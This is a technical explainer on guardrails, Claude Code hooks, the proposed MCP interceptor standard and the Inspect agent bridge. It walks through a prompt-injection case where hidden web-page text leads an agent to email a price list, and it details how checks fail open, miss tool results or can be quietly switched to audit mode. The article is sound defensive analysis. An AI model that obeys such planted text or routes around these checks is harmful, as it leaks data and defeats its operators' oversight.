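Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds. Its main model takes one second to respond, and its guardrail, which uses another model to detect fraud, takes three.

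1. A fraudulent request arrives, and the SDK starts the guardrail and the main model together.
2. After one second, the main model returns a call to the refund tool.
3. Half a second later, the tool issues the refund.
4. After three seconds, the guardrail identifies the fraud and its tripwire halts the run.

The application receives an error indicating that the guardrail stopped the request, but the tool has already issued the refund. The SDK cannot reverse a tool's actions. If the company's log recorded only the error, someone reading it later might conclude that the guardrail had prevented the refund.

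The developer can make the guardrail blocking by setting `runInParallel` to false. The main model then starts only after the guardrail has allowed the request, so every honest customer waits three seconds longer. OpenAI's sample input guardrails all use this setting, but a guardrail runs in parallel if the developer leaves the line out.

A compromise is to keep the input guardrail parallel and put a second check on the refund tool. The agent can then look up the order and draft a reply while the input guardrail is still running. The second check must be able to block a bad refund on its own, because a tool guardrail does not wait for the input guardrail's result. Human approval would also work, though refunds, and only refunds, would take longer.

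The parallel mode makes more sense for an agent that only answers questions, because a late tripwire mainly wastes tokens. It is riskier for an agent that can send messages, spend money or delete files. Google's and Microsoft's guides describe no equivalent mode. Callbacks and middleware in their frameworks normally finish checking a request before the next step begins.

Developers face a similar choice with a model's output. Examples for OpenAI's Guardrails library include a "Streaming (fast)" version, which shows the answer while the checks run, and a "Blocking (slow)" version, which completes the checks before showing it.

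In the C# version of Microsoft's framework, a developer who supplies only middleware for complete replies loses streaming. The framework waits for the whole reply so that the middleware can inspect it. Microsoft also offers a way to register middleware without losing streaming, but that middleware can check only the input.

### Checks that cover only the first input

OpenAI's input guardrails run on an agent's first input but do not run again when the harness sends tool results to the model. That first input is usually a small part of what the model receives.

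An agent might have two function tools, one for fetching web pages and one for sending email. It might also have an input guardrail and an output guardrail, both in blocking mode.

1. An employee asks for a summary of a supplier's web page. The input guardrail examines the request and allows it.
2. The model calls the fetching tool. The page contains hidden text telling AI agents to send the company's price list to an outside address.
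3. The harness adds the page to the conversation and calls the model again. The input guardrail does not run.
4. The model follows the hidden text and calls the email tool. The output guardrail does not run, because this is not the final output.
5. The model writes an ordinary summary of the page. The output guardrail examines the summary and allows it.

Both guardrails worked as OpenAI describes, but the price list still left the company. Faster or more accurate guardrails would not have prevented this, because neither one received the page or the email.

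Each framework has hooks that could catch this. In OpenAI's SDK, a tool guardrail could check the fetched page or the email's recipient, but it could not check the page if the agent used a web tool hosted by OpenAI, since tool guardrails do not cover those. In ADK, a callback could examine the page after the tool runs or before the next model call. In Microsoft's framework, chat middleware runs for every model call, including those that carry tool results. Agent middleware surrounds the whole run, so, like OpenAI's input and output guardrails, it cannot inspect tool results during the run.

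The check also has to search the right part of the conversation. Google's sample guardrail runs before each model call, but it searches only the user's latest message for its blocked word. If a developer changed only the blocked word, the check would still run after every tool result without examining the result itself.

Detecting hidden instructions in a web page is difficult because an attacker can phrase them in countless ways. Checking the email is easier, since the company can list the addresses the agent may write to. For applications where one agent directs others, OpenAI recommends putting such checks next to the tool that has an effect on the outside world. A check on the email tool would stop the price list from going to an unknown address, whether the request came from a web page, another agent or the employee.

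## Claude Code hooks and who may install them

OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's frameworks mostly leave the choice of hooks to the developer who builds the agent. Claude Code is a finished agent, and its user, a project's maintainers, a company's administrators and plugin developers can each add their own hooks. All of these hooks can run in the same session.

### Events and handlers

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events at which Claude Code can run a hook. `SessionStart` and `SessionEnd` occur once per session. `UserPromptSubmit` occurs once per turn, before the model receives a prompt, and `Stop` occurs when the model finishes responding. `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` occur before and after almost every tool call. Others include a change of model, a request for the user's permission, and the shortening of a long conversation.

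The developer chooses one of five types of handler to respond to an event.

| Handler | What Claude Code does | Usual time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | Runs a shell command on the user's machine and gives it a description of the event | 10 minutes |
| HTTP | Sends the description to a web address | 10 minutes |
| MCP tool | Calls a tool on a connected Model Context Protocol server | 10 minutes |
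| Prompt | Sends the description and a written rule to a Claude model, which returns a decision | 30 seconds |
| Agent | Starts a second agent, which can read files and search code before it returns a decision | 60 seconds |

Agent handlers are experimental, and Anthropic recommends command handlers for production work. Some events accept only certain handler types. At the start of a session, for example, Claude Code runs only command and MCP tool handlers.

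When several hooks match an event, Claude Code runs them in parallel. This avoids the ordering mistakes possible with LangChain's middleware, but it also means that a hook cannot depend on another having finished first.

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. Hooks from settings files and plugins run for the subagent's tool calls too, so a company does not have to add the same check to each subagent.

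### A check on a delete command

Anthropic's main example is a hook that blocks `rm -rf`, a shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The hook's configuration names the `PreToolUse` event and has two filters. The `matcher` filter selects the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and the `if` filter selects commands that use `rm`. The handler is a short script.

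1. The model calls the Bash tool with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code triggers `PreToolUse` before running it.
2. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher and finds a match.
3. Claude Code compares the command with the `if` filter and finds another match, so it starts the script. For a command such as `npm test`, it would not start the script at all.
4. The script reads the command, finds `rm -rf` in it, and prints the decision "deny" with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook".
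5. Claude Code does not run the command, and it gives the reason to the model.

If the model had tried to delete a single file with `rm file.txt`, the script would have run, found nothing to block, and exited without printing a decision. Claude Code then continues with its normal permission checks, which may include asking the user, rather than treating the missing decision as approval. The script's author therefore has to identify only the commands to forbid and can leave the rest to those checks.

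The sample script searches for one exact string, so it would miss some commands that delete files. The model also keeps working after a denial. Once it has the reason for the denial, it may choose a safer command, or it may try to get the same result in a way the script does not recognise.

### What a hook can return

A `PreToolUse` hook can return four decisions. "Deny" stops the call, "ask" asks the user to confirm it, and "allow" usually skips the permission prompt. "Defer" pauses the call so that another program can collect an answer and resume it later, and works only in non-interactive sessions.

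If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow". A plugin that approves everything therefore cannot overrule a company's hook that refuses a call. Permission rules in the settings also specify whether Claude Code should allow, refuse or ask about particular tools and commands. Claude Code still applies the rules for refusing and asking after a hook returns "allow", so the plugin cannot overrule those either.

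A label on an "ask" prompt shows whether the hook came from settings, a plugin or a skill. An "allow" leaves less evidence because the hook's reason goes only to Claude Code's debug log.

A hook can also replace a tool's inputs before the tool runs. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the new inputs, and if the hook also returns "ask", the user reviews the changed version. This is safer than LangChain's default approval middleware, where other code can alter a call after a person has approved it.

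In auto mode, a classifier model reviews many tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's server reviews the inputs as the agent wrote them, and a hook may change them afterward. Claude Code can deny a call changed this way, and the agent can then submit the new version for review. However, in terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic, command hooks can usually change Bash commands and file edits without this denial, so an auditor should not assume that the classifier reviewed exactly what ran.

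Hooks can also replace tool output. According to the current reference, a `PostToolUse` hook can return an `updatedToolOutput` field, which Claude Code sends to the model instead of the real result. An older field did this only for MCP tools. A company could use the newer field to remove passwords from any file before the model reads it.

When a hook replaces a built-in tool's output, the replacement must have the same structure as the original. The Bash tool, for example, returns an object with four fields. If a hook meant to redact a password returned a plain sentence instead, Claude Code would ignore it and send the original output to the model, including the password. The hook runs after the tool, so it can't prevent anything the tool does. Claude Code's telemetry captures the original output before the hook runs, which would help an investigator find out what the hook changed but would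 also leave the password in the telemetry.

Many hooks can add text to the model's context. This text does not appear as a chat message, but Claude Code saves it in the session's transcript. Anthropic advises developers to write it as factual statements, such as "The deployment target is production". Text that reads like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection (instructions planted by an attacker), and the model may then show the text to the user instead of using it.

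A `UserPromptSubmit` hook can block the user's prompt or add text alongside it, but cannot rewrite it. Blocking a prompt that contains a secret keeps the secret from the model, though it can remain in the transcript and prompt history on the user's disk.

Hooks can also change what reaches people and outside services. A `MessageDisplay` hook replaces the model's words on the user's screen, while the transcript and the model's context keep the original. Anthropic suggests using it to hide API keys or internal host names, but a hostile hook could hide a warning. An `ElicitationResult` hook can edit a user's form answers before an MCP server receives them.

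### Where hooks come from

| Source | Where the hooks apply | Who can add them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed settings | Across an organisation | Its administrators |
| User settings | All of one user's projects | The user |
| Project settings | One project, for everyone who has a copy | Anyone who can commit to its repository |
| Local settings | One project on one machine | The user |
| Plugin | Wherever the plugin is enabled | The plugin's author |
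| Skill | The rest of a session, once the user or model invokes the skill | The skill's author |
| Subagent | While that subagent runs | The author of the subagent's file |

Anthropic says administrators can deliver managed settings to users' machines remotely when a user signs in, or through the device-management systems that companies already use. They can also place a file called `managed-settings.json` on each machine, which Anthropic describes as the quickest method.

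For most settings, a value from one source replaces a value from another, but Claude Code merges hooks from different sources. If several settings files contain the same handler, it runs once. User, project and local settings can add hooks to the managed ones but cannot remove them, so a developer cannot replace the company's delete check with a weaker version by writing another hook. However, each new source also brings in more people's code.

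Project hooks are the riskiest kind for someone who downloads an unfamiliar repository, because they arrive with the code. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from any settings file until the user agrees in a dialog to trust the folder. Trusting a parent folder can also cover the folders inside it.

Scripts and automated pipelines usually start Claude Code in its non-interactive mode. Anthropic warns that this mode never shows the trust dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so a repository's hooks can run even if nobody has agreed to trust it. Anyone automating Claude Code over other people's repositories should first review the repositories' settings files or turn hooks off for that run. The rule is stricter for subagent files, for which a non-interactive session does not count as accepting the dialog.

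Claude Code lets a repository supply hooks that run shell commands, but restricts some project settings that could do far less damage. Anthropic's *Settings reference* explains that project settings cannot define shortcuts for the Vim editing mode, because "A repository can't remap your keystrokes."

### Restricting hooks to the organisation's own

If an administrator sets `allowManagedHooksOnly` in managed settings, Claude Code blocks hooks from user, project and local settings and from plugins. It exempts plugins that the managed settings force on, so a company can still distribute its checks as a plugin. The company is then trusting whoever can publish updates to that plugin.

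The `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting also restricts other features that run commands. A user can normally write a command that produces the status line below the prompt, or one that suggests file names. Under this setting, Claude Code runs only the managed versions of these commands. It also disables plugins that it would obtain by running a command, unless the administrator permits them with another setting. Without these restrictions, a user could install much the same code through these features instead of through a hook.

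A less restrictive option, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, blocks hooks from user and project files but allows those from plugins. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, an administrator can apply the same lock to skills, subagents and MCP servers, together or one by one. This option suits a company that already controls which plugins its developers can install, since developers could otherwise still add hooks by installing a plugin.

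Anyone can set `disableAllHooks` to turn off their own hooks temporarily, but only managed settings can disable managed hooks. Otherwise, users could opt out of their company's policy. The restriction prevents changes through Claude Code's own settings, though it probably would not stop someone with full control of the machine from editing the managed file.

Project settings override user settings, so if a user turns off all hooks in their user settings and then opens a project whose settings contain `"disableAllHooks": false`, hooks run again. To turn hooks off regardless of the project's settings, the user has to pass `disableAllHooks` when starting Claude Code, though even this does not turn off managed hooks.

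### When a hook fails

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, most commonly 1. Claude Code blocks a tool call when a hook exits with code 2, but not when it exits with code 1 and prints no valid decision. A programmer who follows the usual convention could therefore write a policy check that detects violations but doesn't block them.

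| What the `PreToolUse` hook does | Result by default |
| --- | --- |
| Exits with code 2 | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Exits with code 1 and prints no decision | The call goes ahead |
| Fails to start because its path is wrong | The call goes ahead |
| Prints a badly formed decision and exits with code 0 | The call goes ahead |
| Reaches its time limit | The call goes ahead |
| Cannot reach its web address | The call goes ahead |

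In each row where the call goes ahead, Claude Code still applies its normal permission checks. It also shows the user an error notice for many of these failures. Anthropic advises developers to look for the notice the first time a policy hook runs, because a mistyped path can disable the hook.

Failing open is reasonable for a hook that formats files. For security checks, version 2.1.295 added an `onFailure` setting. When it is set to "block", Claude Code stops the action if the hook crashes, cannot start, times out or returns invalid output. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving out the hook's script and asking for a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should refuse to run.

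The setting works only for command and HTTP handlers. If a company's check is a tool on an MCP server and the server is disconnected, the action goes ahead. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background, which cannot block the agent's work, much like a guardrail that finishes late in OpenAI's parallel mode.

Some failures block the action even without `onFailure`. If an application embeds Claude Code and registers its own function as a `PreToolUse` hook, a timeout in that function blocks the call. On Windows, a failed command hook can also block a tool call if Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, is missing. Installing Git for Windows later could therefore make an unchanged hook fail open instead of closed, unless the hook sets `onFailure` explicitly.

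A company might use a hook at the `Stop` event to keep the agent working until all its tests pass. To prevent an endless loop, Claude Code lets the turn end after the hook has continued it eight times in a row without the model calling a tool, so the hook cannot guarantee that the tests pass before the agent stops.

### Rules that belong in the permission system

Shell commands are difficult to filter because one line can contain several commands, some nested inside others. Claude Code checks each command against the `if` filter, and if it cannot work out which commands a line contains, it runs the hook. Anthropic still calls the filter "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for anything that Claude Code must always allow or always refuse.

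A `PreToolUse` hook runs only when the model calls a tool. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents itself, without a tool call, so a hook that guards the Read tool would not run. A permission rule that denies reading the file would still apply.

A hook's configuration can look complete even though a wrong matcher keeps the hook from starting, and the user sees no failure notice because the hook never runs. On Windows without Git Bash, for example, Claude Code runs shell commands through a PowerShell tool, so a hook that matches only "Bash" never runs. A matcher with only the first part of an MCP server's tool names also matches none of its tools, because Claude Code looks for a tool with exactly that name.

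Hooks are more useful than fixed permission rules for decisions that depend on circumstances. A rule can forbid an agent to read a certain folder, but it takes code to allow a deployment only if the tests have passed and a colleague has approved it. A company could use both, with permission rules for actions it never wants and hooks for actions that need checking case by case.

### Changes during a session

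Claude Code watches its settings files and normally applies changes to hooks without a restart. An administrator can therefore repair a faulty check while people are working. Someone who gains write access to a settings file can also add or remove hooks in a running session.

A `ConfigChange` hook runs when a settings or skill file changes during a session. It can record the change or block it from taking effect. It cannot block a change to managed settings, and it does not run when those settings arrive from Anthropic's servers. When the hook blocks a change, Claude Code writes a line to its debug log but does not notify the user or the model. A company that relies on `ConfigChange` for auditing would want the hook to keep its own record.

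Skills can add hooks partway through a session. Claude Code registers them when the user or the model invokes the skill, and by default they run until the session ends. A model that loads a skill for one small task could change what happens to every later tool call. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample that downloads a team's shared skills from a repository at the start of each session. Anyone who can change that repository can supply new hooks to the whole team, unless an administrator has restricted hooks.

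A hook's effects can also outlast the hook. When Claude Code is about to ask for permission, a hook can answer for the user and attach new permission rules. It can have Claude Code save these rules to the user's settings, so removing the hook would not remove the rules. Anyone investigating a hostile hook would have to check the saved permissions too.

### Independence from the model and access to the machine

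The main advantage of a command hook, as with LangChain's middleware, is that it works whether or not the model follows instructions. The script in Anthropic's example receives the actual command and applies the same test every time, regardless of any justification the model generates.

Prompt and agent handlers offer less of this independence. They can check things that a simple script cannot, such as whether the agent has finished everything the user asked for. But a model again makes the decision, and it reads text from the agent's work, which may include text written by an attacker.

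A command hook runs with all of the user's permissions on the machine. Anthropic warns that it can "modify, delete, or access any files your user account can access". Even the script that blocks `rm -rf` could delete every file the user owns. Claude Code also gives each command hook the path to the conversation's transcript and most of its own environment variables, which often contain passwords and API keys. A hook that only needs to format a file could therefore copy both the conversation and the keys. Administrators can have Claude Code remove some of those variables before the hook runs.

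An HTTP handler avoids running new code on the user's machine, but it sends details of the agent's work to a server. Whoever controls that server can return altered inputs or tool results. Administrators can limit where Claude Code's HTTP hooks send data by listing the allowed addresses, but a company would still have to protect the server.

A short, reviewed script is probably worth the added risk if it guards against destructive commands or leaks of customer data. The case is weaker for a convenience hook from an unfamiliar plugin, which needs the same trust and prevents much less harm. Anthropic's sample keeps its script in the project's folder, so anyone who can commit to the project can weaken the check by editing the script, without changing the hook's configuration. `ConfigChange` would not detect that edit because it covers settings and skill files. A company that puts the hook in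 managed settings should therefore keep the script where neither the project's contributors nor the agent can change it.

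## The proposed interceptor standard for the Model Context Protocol

A company that writes a check as a Claude Code hook has to rewrite it for LangChain, and again for Google's ADK. In November 2025, Sambhav Kothari of the financial data company Bloomberg proposed adding a shared format for such checks to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a client inside the harness sends requests to servers, programs that offer tools or data. Under the proposal, a server could also offer interceptors, which would inspect or change messages. A tool runs when the model calls it, but ordinary code would call an interceptor at a fixed point, regardless of what the model does.

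### Status of the proposal

MCP's maintainers number each Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and Kothari's became SEP-1763. The following April, a colleague at Bloomberg, Degiorgio (2026), rewrote much of the text in *Updated SEP*. That month the project chartered a working group, which now has five leads from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and the retailer Nordstrom, according to Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*. *ADR-005* (2026) records that the original proposal closed on 22 April and a new draft replaced it. The document comes from MCP Hangar, which makes a proxy for MCP traffic and plans to follow the standard.

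Interceptors are not part of MCP yet. In late November 2026, the proposal index on the Model Context Protocol website listed no accepted or final proposals about them. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* classes the interceptor code as experimental, so anything in it may change at any time. To reach the next stage, beta, the working group needs an accepted proposal and an implementation in one of MCP's official software development kits. A stable extension needs two independent implementations that work together, one for clients and one for servers. Even stable extensions are off until a developer turns them on.

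Progress may be slow, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, has five priority areas and does not mention interceptors. Proposals outside those areas wait longer and need stronger justification. The draft also needs updating. Its original text let interceptors check a server's requests to use the client's model or to list the client's folders, and MCP has since deprecated both features.

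### Too many incompatible proxies

MCP's supporters often say it is meant to solve an "M × N" problem. If each of M applications needs a separate connector for each of N tools, developers have to write M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or M + N in total. According to the abstract of a talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026), companies have recreated the problem one level up, because each builds its own proxies and sidecars (helper programs that run next to an application and handle its messages) to control MCP traffic.

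A company with five agent products and eight checks might have to write 40 integrations today, compared with 13 under a common standard. The real saving would be smaller, because some products already share a framework and some checks would still need changes for particular tools.

agentgateway, a gateway for agent traffic, has its own protocol for outside guardrails, called ExtMCP, so a check written for it would need an adapter to work elsewhere. In *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, a draft for a rival standard, Gaikwad (2026) makes the broader complaint that no specification defines how proxies and gateways between agents and tools must behave.

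Bloomberg's interest comes from ASKB, an agent it launched in January 2026 for users of its financial terminal. AAIF's *Building Trust Into the Protocol*, a report on a Bloomberg talk, lists the risks the company wants to control, including disclosure of non-public information, unauthorised financial advice and market manipulation. Bloomberg wants the same controls to apply wherever data passes between tools.

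### Validators and mutators

The revised draft has two types of interceptor. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), in *Interceptors for MCP*, write a validator as a function

*V*: (*P*; *T*) → *D*

*P* is the payload, meaning the content of the message. *T* is the target, which specifies the events the validator covers, such as a tool call, and whether it covers requests or responses. *D* is the decision to accept or block the message. A mutator takes the same inputs but returns a new payload, *P′*:

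*M*: (*P*; *T*) → *P′*

A validator might block a sentence that contains a social security number, while a mutator might replace the number with "[REDACTED]". Degiorgio and Chan also give examples from Bloomberg's work. One validator checks whether the research cited in an answer exists, and notifies the agent if it doesn't. One mutator adds background, such as an earnings calendar, to a question about a company.

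The distinction between validators and mutators matters for oversight because LangChain, Google and Microsoft let the same function observe and rewrite a message. Under the draft standard, a company could let an outside supplier provide validators but not mutators. A client that follows the draft would then accept only a decision from the supplier, though the supplier would still receive a full copy of every message it checked.

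### Why the observability type became audit mode

The original draft had a third type, observability, for interceptors that only record messages. Degiorgio replaced it with a `mode` setting on the other two types, validators and mutators. In "enforce" mode, a validator can block a message and a mutator can change it. In "audit" mode, a validator logs its decision without blocking the message, and a mutator computes a new payload without applying it.

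Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, who also leads the working group, objected to this in the discussion of the revision. Pedersen argued that three types would be easier to understand, because people expect the result of a validator or mutator to matter, while an observer is just a place to send data. Pedersen also thought that three types would match a similar system in Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, and that audit mode would make it harder to work out when observers run.

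Degiorgio replied that developers were already settling on OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting logs and measurements, and that a separate format in MCP could fragment it. Audit mode also lets a company test a check on real traffic and then start enforcing it by changing one field. Degiorgio answered that audit mode does not affect timing, since a mutator in that mode runs at its usual place in the order.

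Degiorgio's argument is convincing for testing, since a company can find out what a new rule would block before the rule interrupts anyone's work. Pedersen's is stronger for plain logging, since the draft's sample audit logger is now classed as a validator even though it validates nothing. The single field can also switch a rule either way, so someone who can edit it can change an enforced rule to one that only logs.

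### Discovery and invocation

A client calls the method `interceptors/list` to get a list of the interceptors a server offers. The reply describes each one, including its name, type, mode and the events it covers. An interceptor can cover one kind of event or use a wildcard to cover all of them. The client then calls `interceptor/invoke` with the interceptor's name, the event, the payload and an optional time limit.

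An interceptor can run inside the client's program, in a sidecar or on a remote machine. *Implement Go interceptor chain* (Degiorgio, 2026), the version for the Go programming language, uses the same calls for local and remote interceptors, so a company can move a check without rewriting it. A remote interceptor receives only the payload and any context the client adds, so it is much safer than middleware that runs inside the agent's process, as LangChain's does.

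Several interceptors often apply to the same message, forming a chain. The original draft let a server run a whole chain in response to one request. In the revision, the client's software collects the lists of interceptors from all its servers, sorts the interceptors, calls them and combines the results. This keeps the protocol smaller, but makes the checks depend on the client. If a client skipped an interceptor, that interceptor's server would have no record of it, so an auditor could not use the server's log to prove that every message had been checked. MCP Hangar's proxy avoids this problem for the traffic it carries, because it intercepts messages without waiting for a client to submit them.

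### The order of the chain

Validators run in parallel because they don't change the message, so a group of them takes only as long as the slowest one. Mutators run one at a time because each receives the payload that the previous one produced, so their delays add up. They run in order of priority number, lowest first, and mutators with the same number run in alphabetical order by name.

WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026), which describes the original draft, explains why a mutator can have different priorities for requests and responses. Compression should run last when data leaves, after other mutators have finished with the readable text, and decompression has to run first when data arrives so that the other mutators can read it.

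The order in which mutators and validators run depends on whether a message is leaving or entering a trust boundary, the line between a system and others it does not fully trust. A sender runs mutators first, so the validators check the message exactly as it will be sent. A receiver runs validators first, so the mutators process only data that has been checked. The Go version can run the chain inside a server, which receives requests and sends responses. It therefore validates requests before mutating them, and mutates responses before validating them.

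This order protects the boundary better than it protects the tool, because on the receiving side other code can still change a request after it is approved, as with LangChain's approval middleware. The developer would therefore need another check inside the tool.

### A tool request with a phone number

Suppose a support agent uses an outside company's ticket system. The client has a mutator that redacts phone numbers and a validator that rejects any request containing one. The ticket server has its own validator and mutator.

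1. The model calls the ticket tool with the text "Ana can't log in. Call 555-0142." and the priority "urgent".
2. The client sends this payload to the redactor, which returns the same text with "[PHONE]" in place of the number.
3. The client sends the new payload to its validator, which finds no phone number and accepts it.
4. The client sends the request across the trust boundary to the ticket server.
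5. The server's validator confirms that the request has a text and a priority.
6. The server's mutator changes "urgent" to 1, the code its database uses, and the tool creates the ticket.

If the client had run its validator first, it would have rejected a request that the redactor could have repaired. Running both also gives some protection against redactor mistakes, as long as the two do not search for phone numbers in the same flawed way.

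The result also depends on each interceptor's mode and on its `failOpen` setting, which determines what happens if the interceptor crashes or times out. The table assumes the validator is working.

| Redactor | Validator's mode | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce mode, working | Enforce | The request leaves without the number |
| Enforce mode, crashed, `failOpen` false | Either | The client stops the request |
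| Enforce mode, crashed, `failOpen` true | Enforce | The validator finds the number and blocks the request |
| Enforce mode, crashed, `failOpen` true | Audit | The request leaves with the number |
| Audit mode, working | Enforce | The number is still there, so the validator blocks the request |
| Audit mode, working | Audit | The request leaves with the number, and the validator logs a violation |

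If a company tested a new redactor in audit mode while enforcing the validator, the validator would therefore block every request containing a phone number. To avoid this, the company would have to run both in audit mode and accept that phone numbers would be sent out unredacted during the test.

### Failures and authentication

The revised draft requires that interceptors "MUST default to failOpen: false", so a broken check stops the message. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification also makes failing closed the default, while Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default. WorkOS argues that a system that fails open but keeps writing logs may be worse than having no controls, because its records make it look compliant.

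The draft's sample audit logger is an exception and sets `failOpen` to true. If a developer chose audit mode but forgot to set `failOpen` as well, a broken logger could stop the agent's work.

A larger problem is that the interceptor's own server supplies both `mode` and `failOpen` in the description it returns. If a client accepted that description without verifying it, whoever controlled the server could switch a check to audit mode or make it fail open. A careful company would keep its own list of required interceptors and settings, and have the client refuse to run if the server's description differed.

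The draft does little to authenticate interceptors. According to WorkOS, the original text reserved a signature field in each validator's result so that a recipient could one day verify that the validation took place, but the field has no defined use yet. Degiorgio's list of changes in the revision includes nothing about interceptor authentication. For now, a client would have to rely on the connection. TLS can confirm that the client has reached the right host, but not that the host is running the code the company reviewed.

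MCP's roadmap includes work on agent identity, but this would help servers identify the agents that call them, not help agents identify interceptors. The signature on an interceptor's result would also need to cover both the payload and the decision. Otherwise someone could attach a valid "accept" to a different message.

Contributors to the original proposal also disagreed about how to defend against prompt injection. Some wanted interceptors to remove dangerous tools from the list the model receives, since text planted on a web page is less likely to make a model call a tool it has no description of. Others preferred to check each call, because a tool may be safe with some inputs and dangerous with others. A company can do both. Relying only on hiding tools would be unwise, because the planted text could include a hidden tool's name.

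### Reuse and shared failures

MCP Hangar's plans suggest that existing products could adopt the standard without being rebuilt. Its proxy already had rules that could block a message or just log it, and these needed little more than new names. Its developers still had to add mutators, wildcards, the discovery method and a separate `failOpen` setting for each rule. They hoped that following the standard would help sell the product, and listed the unfinished specification as a drawback.

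Reuse should make audits more consistent, since the same validator could apply one policy to agents from several companies. The benefit for logs is less certain, because the revision leaves measurements to OpenTelemetry and removes the original's detailed payload formats. MCP already defines the content of a tool call, but model providers use different formats for requests to a model, so a check on those requests may not work with every provider.

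The working group also excludes the internal hooks of products such as Claude Code. If an agent deletes a file with a built-in shell tool, the command need not pass through MCP, and an MCP interceptor would not receive it. A company would still need hooks for those actions.

The main worry about a shared interceptor is that many agents would depend on it. If 30 agents use one remote redactor that fails closed, an outage stops all 30. An attacker who takes it over can read every message the agents submit and rewrite their tool calls. Validators that run afterward may catch a leaked phone number, but they would probably miss a plausible change, such as a different delivery address.

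Automatic discovery could make this worse. In the Go version, according to pkg.go.dev, a client adds to its chain every interceptor that a connected server lists. A server that at first offered only a validator could later offer a mutator, and the client would add it the next time it built the chain. A company could prevent this by approving each mutator by name and version.

The draft does have one advantage over a gateway that rewrites messages in transit. The client sends each payload to a mutator and gets the result back, so it has both versions and can log what changed. It could also reject changes outside a mutator's job, such as an edit to an address by a mutator meant to redact phone numbers.

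## Inspect: intercepting model calls to test agents

Researchers who test agents also rely on interception. To find out how well a finished agent such as Claude Code works with a particular model, they have to redirect the requests it would normally send to its provider. Inspect, an open-source testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2024, does this with a component called the agent bridge.

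AISI defines an Inspect test as having three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with a correct answer or grading guidance for each. The solver attempts the tasks, and can range from a single model call to a complete agent. The scorer grades the results.

### Redirecting an agent's requests

AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes one version of the bridge for Python agents that run in the same process as Inspect, and another for agents that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container. The evaluator gives the sandboxed agent the address of a small proxy in place of the model provider's address. The proxy passes each request out of the sandbox to Inspect, which sends it to the model under test. The agent's code stays the same, and by default the provider's API keys stay outside the sandbox. AISI warns against using the in-process version with a model that might try to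 bypass controls, because the agent would have access to the host's files and network.

The bridge changes some requests even if the evaluator adds no code. When a sandboxed agent names a model that the evaluator has not listed, the bridge sends the request to the model under test and logs a warning. Claude Code, for example, makes background calls to a smaller model. In a default test, the model under test also handles those calls, so the result may differ from what Claude Code's customers get.

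By default, the bridge also drops the agent's settings for temperature (how random the model's choices are), maximum output length and amount of reasoning. AISI explains that the agent's developers tuned these settings for a different model, and that the wrong values can make requests fail. The bridge still passes on the system prompt, the seed and the agent's ordinary tools. Because it drops some settings, it is not a faithful relay as Xie and colleagues define one. An evaluator can have it forward the dropped settings, but any values in Inspect's own configuration take precedence.

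The sandbox bridge withholds web search, code execution and remote MCP servers unless the evaluator grants them. The provider runs these tools on its own machines, so an agent could use them to reach the internet from a sandbox with no network connection. Inspect logs a warning when it withholds a tool, so someone reading the log can tell whether the model lacked the tool or had it and did not use it.

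### Filters, hooks and approvals

| Mechanism | When it runs | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request filter | Before each model call from a bridged agent | Change the messages, tools and settings |
| Response filter | After the model replies | Change the reply |
| Hook | At set events in a test, including before each model call | Record events; change a model call's input, tools and settings |
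| Approval policy | Before the agent receives a tool call | Approve, reject or modify the call |

AISI's *Changelog* lists response filters among the new features of version 0.3.281, from 15 October 2026. A researcher could use such a filter to test how an agent handles the kind of altered reply a hostile gateway might send.

A filter also runs for any subagents, so a filter that counts turns or adds instructions has to check which agent made the request. If Inspect cannot identify the agent, its standard check treats the request as the main agent's. This keeps the filter working but may apply it to a subagent by mistake.

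According to AISI's *Hooks*, if a hook raises an error, Inspect normally logs a warning and continues the test. A safety monitor written as a hook would therefore fail open. The one exception is an error reporting that the test has exceeded a limit, so a hook can stop a test that has used too much money or time.

Installing a package that registers a hook enables the hook, unless the hook's own code turns it off. A package for drawing charts could therefore rewrite the model's input. Hooks can also read and replace API keys. An administrator can make Inspect refuse to start unless certain hooks are present, but this does not block other hooks.

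Approval policies are stricter about changes. According to AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approver can alter a call only by returning a "modify" decision with a new call. If the approver's code edits the original call in place and then approves it, the call does not run. This prevents the silent edits that LangChain's hooks can make.

An approval covers a command but not everything the command then does. With most current GPT models, for example, Codex writes a script that calls its MCP tools instead of calling each one separately. An approval policy reviews the script as a whole but not the individual calls it makes.

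### One run, from request to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent can fix an invoice program that adds sales tax twice. The dataset contains the instructions and the correct total, £120. The evaluator runs the agent in a sandbox with no network connection and sets a policy that rejects commands to delete folders.

1. Inspect starts the sandbox and gives the agent its instructions.
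2. The agent sends a request to the proxy. The request names the agent's usual model, sets a temperature, and includes a shell tool and a web search tool.
3. The bridge redirects the request to the model under test without the temperature or the web search tool. The evaluator's filter adds a note that the agent has no internet access.
4. The model returns a command to delete the invoice folder and start again. The policy rejects it, and Inspect sends the model an explanation. The model then returns a command that edits the program, and the agent receives only this second command.
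5. The agent runs the command and includes the output in its next request. The cycle continues until the agent stops.
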